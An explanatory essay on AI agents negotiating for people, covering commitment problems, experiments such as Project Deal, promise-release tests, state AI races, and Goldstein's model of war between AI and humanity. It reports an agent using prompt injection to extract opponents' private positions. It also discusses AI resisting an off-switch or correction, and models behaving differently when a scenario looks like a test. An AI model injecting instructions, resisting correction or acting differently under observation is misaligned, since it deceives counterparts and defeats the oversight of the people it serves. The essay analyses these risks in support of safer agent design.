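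Ordinary mistakes are another reason to let users step in. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent whose user hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. The agent negotiated the price down from $1,000 and bought the phone for $900. A user who could step in would have avoided spending $400 more than planned.

An agent that accepts every correction will also accept an order to break an agreement. One partial solution is to separate the power to stop an agent from the power to take more. Suppose a third party already holds the prize and will divide it 7–3 even if A shuts its agent down. A can still stop its agent but can't get a larger share by doing so. This could work for money in escrow, but not for territory that A's army could occupy.

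### Agents already negotiating

PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to agree on binding terms with suppliers, and that the agents handle more negotiations than human teams could.

Research on how well AI agents bargain is also reaching a wider public. Yale University publicised an analysis on 5 December 2026 of which of five leading AI models comes out ahead in simulated negotiations, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The announcement did not name the models, but the description matches the study that Bergemann and colleagues published in April. The five models in that study date from 2025 and are well behind the best now available.

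In that study, each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. Buyers that conceded quickly got the smallest share of the gain and closed the fewest deals. When no price could suit both sides, some sellers agreed to sell at a loss, even though every agent had instructions to check each price against its limit. The rate ranged from zero for o3 to 2.3 per cent for GPT-4.1.

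*Project Deal* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents traded real goods for 69 employees, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic also ran versions in which some people were represented by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against a median price of $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

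People represented by the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

A follow-up with 201 employees who swapped books found another weakness. Each person talked to Claude for about five minutes, and the agent then guessed which of two books that person would prefer. It was right for 61 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) concludes that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about the people they represented.

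It is less clear how tough an agent should be. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference in Project Deal. In the book experiment, ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus helped about six times as much. But *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition of more than 180,000 negotiations in which warm agents did better than cold ones. Opponents routinely walked away from one agent that was told that only winning mattered.

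### What courts can and cannot settle

Most of these agents bargain where courts can enforce a contract, so reneging is less of a worry than it is between states. The bigger risks for a commercial user are that its agent might be weaker than the other side's, misunderstand what the user wants, or agree to something it had no authority to accept.

The last of these can become a legal dispute. Under ordinary agency law, a person can be bound by a deal their human representative had no permission to make, if the person led the other side to believe the representative had that authority. It is less certain how courts will apply this rule to a buyer whose AI agent spends $900 instead of $500. Anthropic wrote in April that policy and legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

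Anthropic has since asked law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while keeping the outcome reasonable, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander 2026). The article is a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report based on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment. One idea is for the user to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The company is also considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

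A signed mandate could help the user bargain as well as settle who is responsible. If the other side can see that an agent has no authority to pay more than $500, that limit becomes more credible, as Schelling's argument suggests. But a user who can sign a new mandate in a minute has not really committed to anything. Frequent check-ins weaken the commitment further, because they give the other side a reason to hold out until the agent asks for permission to pay more. Check-ins are still sensible for most users, who have more to lose from a bad purchase than from a slightly worse price.

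### Who can cancel an agent's promise

A company's agent usually takes instructions from more than one person. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* tested how agents handle this in 1,440 scripted workplace chat conversations. In a typical one, the agent promises Alice to book a room once the agenda is final, and someone later tells it not to bother. Under the paper's rule, only Alice, someone she has named to decide, or someone the operator's policy authorises can release the agent, so seniority alone is not enough.

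Without a written policy, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83 per cent of cases when an ordinary colleague directly cancelled it, and in every case when Alice's manager did. The larger of two Qwen models did so in 89 and 97 per cent of cases respectively, but it also dropped 31 per cent of promises that nobody had cancelled. The smaller Qwen model still booked the room in 69 per cent of cases when Alice herself had cancelled, usually after acknowledging the cancellation.

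The researchers then added a paragraph saying who may cancel a request and when to check with the person who made it. The table shows its effect, in per cent, on how often the agent obeyed a colleague who told it to go ahead after Alice had cancelled, and on how often it handled the whole situation correctly, including telling Alice when it needed to.

| Model | Obeyed the colleague, no policy | Obeyed the colleague, with policy | Correct, no policy | Correct, with policy |
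|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94 | 89 | 32 | 44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 11 | 35 | 63 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 100 | 94 | 36 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67 | 44 | 25 | 35 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 72 | 44 | 29 | 49 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 | 0 | 50 | 81 |

Having the agent keep a written record of its promises also helped. Together, the record and the policy raised GPT-6 Luna's rate of correct handling from 49 to 83 per cent. The agent could use the policy to check who could release it from a promise and the record to check whether anyone had.

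These promises were between colleagues. In a negotiation, the promise is owed to a rival, and the people most likely to want it cancelled are on the agent's own side. Suppose seven people at A can message its agent, the agent obeys any of them, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of cancelling the deal. The promise then survives with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. In the two-stage game, B should accept a promise of 5 only if it is at least 50 per cent sure that the promise will be kept, so here it should fight, even though each person at A is 90 per cent reliable.

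A policy that lets only B release the promise would help, but A wrote the policy and can delete it. Such a policy also seems to conflict with oversight, since the agent would have to resist its own managers. The conflict is smaller if the managers can always stop the agent from acting but can't cancel the debt. Similarly, a company can order its employees to stop work on a contract, but it still owes the customer whatever the contract requires.

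### A race for advanced AI

States have no court to enforce their agreements, and AI may change how strong they are. Some writers fear that the first country to build AI far more capable than people would gain a decisive advantage, perhaps by inventing new weapons or finding a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Other countries could then do little to punish it for breaking earlier agreements. Knowing this, they might attack before it built such AI.

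Suppose A and B have 10 to divide this year and 90 over all later years. They are evenly matched now, each would lose 10 by fighting, and the winner would take everything. By next year, A will have AI that makes it unbeatable. B's expected payoff from fighting now is 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40. A can offer B all of this year's 10, but B can't count on getting anything after that, so B attacks. Both would have preferred an equal split, which would give them 50 each. The problem is worse than in Powell's two-year example because 90 of the 100 comes after the shift in power, when B can't hold A to its promises.

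The best reply is that war between nuclear powers would cost far more than 10. If it cost each side 45, fighting would be worth only 5 to B, and A could keep the peace by giving up half of this year's prize. In Nanjing, too, preventive wars became much rarer when war was expensive. B would also have to be confident that A's project will succeed and bring lasting dominance, and both are guesses. If the advantage builds over a decade, A can compensate B gradually.

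This reply is convincing about all-out war but less so about sabotage. A state might lose very little by launching a cyberattack on a data centre, and in 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to prevent a much smaller shift in power. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, and that this threat could deter such bids. Deterrence depends on each side knowing how far the other has got. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show what is running inside it. Better information could calm a rival that had overestimated the danger, but it could also alarm one that had underestimated it.

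One proposed remedy is to build AI that would refuse to help its own government overpower other countries. This is Schelling's delegate on a much larger scale, and it has the same flaw, because the government could retrain the AI. Rivals would need some way to know that the government couldn't do so secretly.

### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict in which AI systems are themselves one of the sides. The argument is about future systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. Goldstein says the model would not apply if AI were vastly stronger, because the stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting.

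Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war between them. Scores on multiple-choice tests don't translate into chances of victory, there has never been such a war to learn from, and people may underestimate an opponent they think of as a tool. Even if both sides agreed on the odds, war could still break out because AI systems would probably keep getting stronger. More data and computing power make models more capable, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AI that improves AI could speed this up. As its relative power declined, humanity would have a reason to fight early, and the AI systems might expect this and strike first.

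Some possible bargains would themselves shift power, as giving Stalin the islands he wanted from Finland would have. If people let AI systems improve themselves a little, those systems become a little stronger and can ask for more. If AI systems accept an off-switch, they become weaker and have to trust people not to use it unfairly. Accepting the correction that developers want is therefore a large concession for an AI system whose goals conflict with ours, although one that shared our goals would have little reason to object.

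Goldstein also argues that a war would be hard to limit. Countries at war have often avoided certain weapons or stopped at a shoreline because each expected the other to recognise the same limit. Schelling called these obvious limits focal points. AI systems may have no cities or civilians of their own to protect, and their data centres may be in the middle of human cities. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does better by holding back only if the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

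Goldstein calls this a commitment problem, but miscoordination describes it better. If one side holds back, the other gets 0.4 by also holding back and 0.3 by escalating, so neither would gain by breaking an agreement to limit the war. They need a shared expectation, and talking could help create one, so there is more hope of fixing missing focal points than shifting power.

The most important reply is that people control much of the shift. At least for now, they decide how much computing power to use for training AI, whereas Germany before the First World War could not control how fast Russia's economy grew. People could slow the shift without attacking anyone, and Goldstein recommends limits on how fast capabilities grow and on AI that improves AI. Goldstein also cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational sides can usually bargain their way through gradual shifts. Trade with AI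 systems that could own property would give both sides more to lose from war.

Before releasing a model, developers can also run copies of it through a thousand invented crises and watch how they behave, which no government can do with a foreign leader. The results are less useful if the model behaves differently when a scenario looks like a test.

These replies weaken the claim that war would be likely, but they depend on people acting together. A company or country that slows down may fall behind one that doesn't, and without enforcement, each has a reason to break an agreement to slow down. Competition could therefore prevent companies and countries from managing the shift that Goldstein worries about.

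### Matching the remedy to the cause

When agents fail to agree because of hidden information, the principal should look for facts it can prove. A supplier could show audited costs or a competing offer, as long as the other side can't use the evidence to take the whole gain. The principal should not give its agent private information the agent doesn't need. In the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, one successful agent used prompt injection (hiding instructions in a message so that the model reading it obeys them) to trick its opponents into revealing their private positions. A separate program could hold the user's limit and block any deal that breaks it, so that the negotiating agent could not reveal the exact figure.

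If the obstacle to a deal is that one side would gain by breaking it, a better negotiator won't help. The two sides need a contract, a deposit, or staged payments, and they should agree on these terms before the balance of power changes. They should also write down who can change each agent's instructions and who can release the agent from a promise. Governments have fewer options, but they can try to make a shift in power slower or easier to observe.

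Agents make errors, so they need to be tested. One way is to run an agent against programs with known limits and count the good deals it misses and the bad ones it accepts. This is a better test than user satisfaction, since the people with weaker agents in Project Deal were about as happy as the rest. According to Colliander, Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents may need something like the licensing exams that human brokers take, plus a check that the agent has understood its client. Spending limits should be set in the payment system, so that an agent can't exceed them by mistake.

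Training can correct some errors and introduce others. When Bergemann and colleagues trained small Qwen models on examples of bargaining, the models' share of the gain roughly doubled, but they closed fewer deals. Further training by trial and error restored the number of deals but reversed part of the increase in their share. The rewards in this stage did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a foolish acceptance, so the models learned to close deals. Developers who want an agent to accept good deals and refuse bad ones have to reward both.
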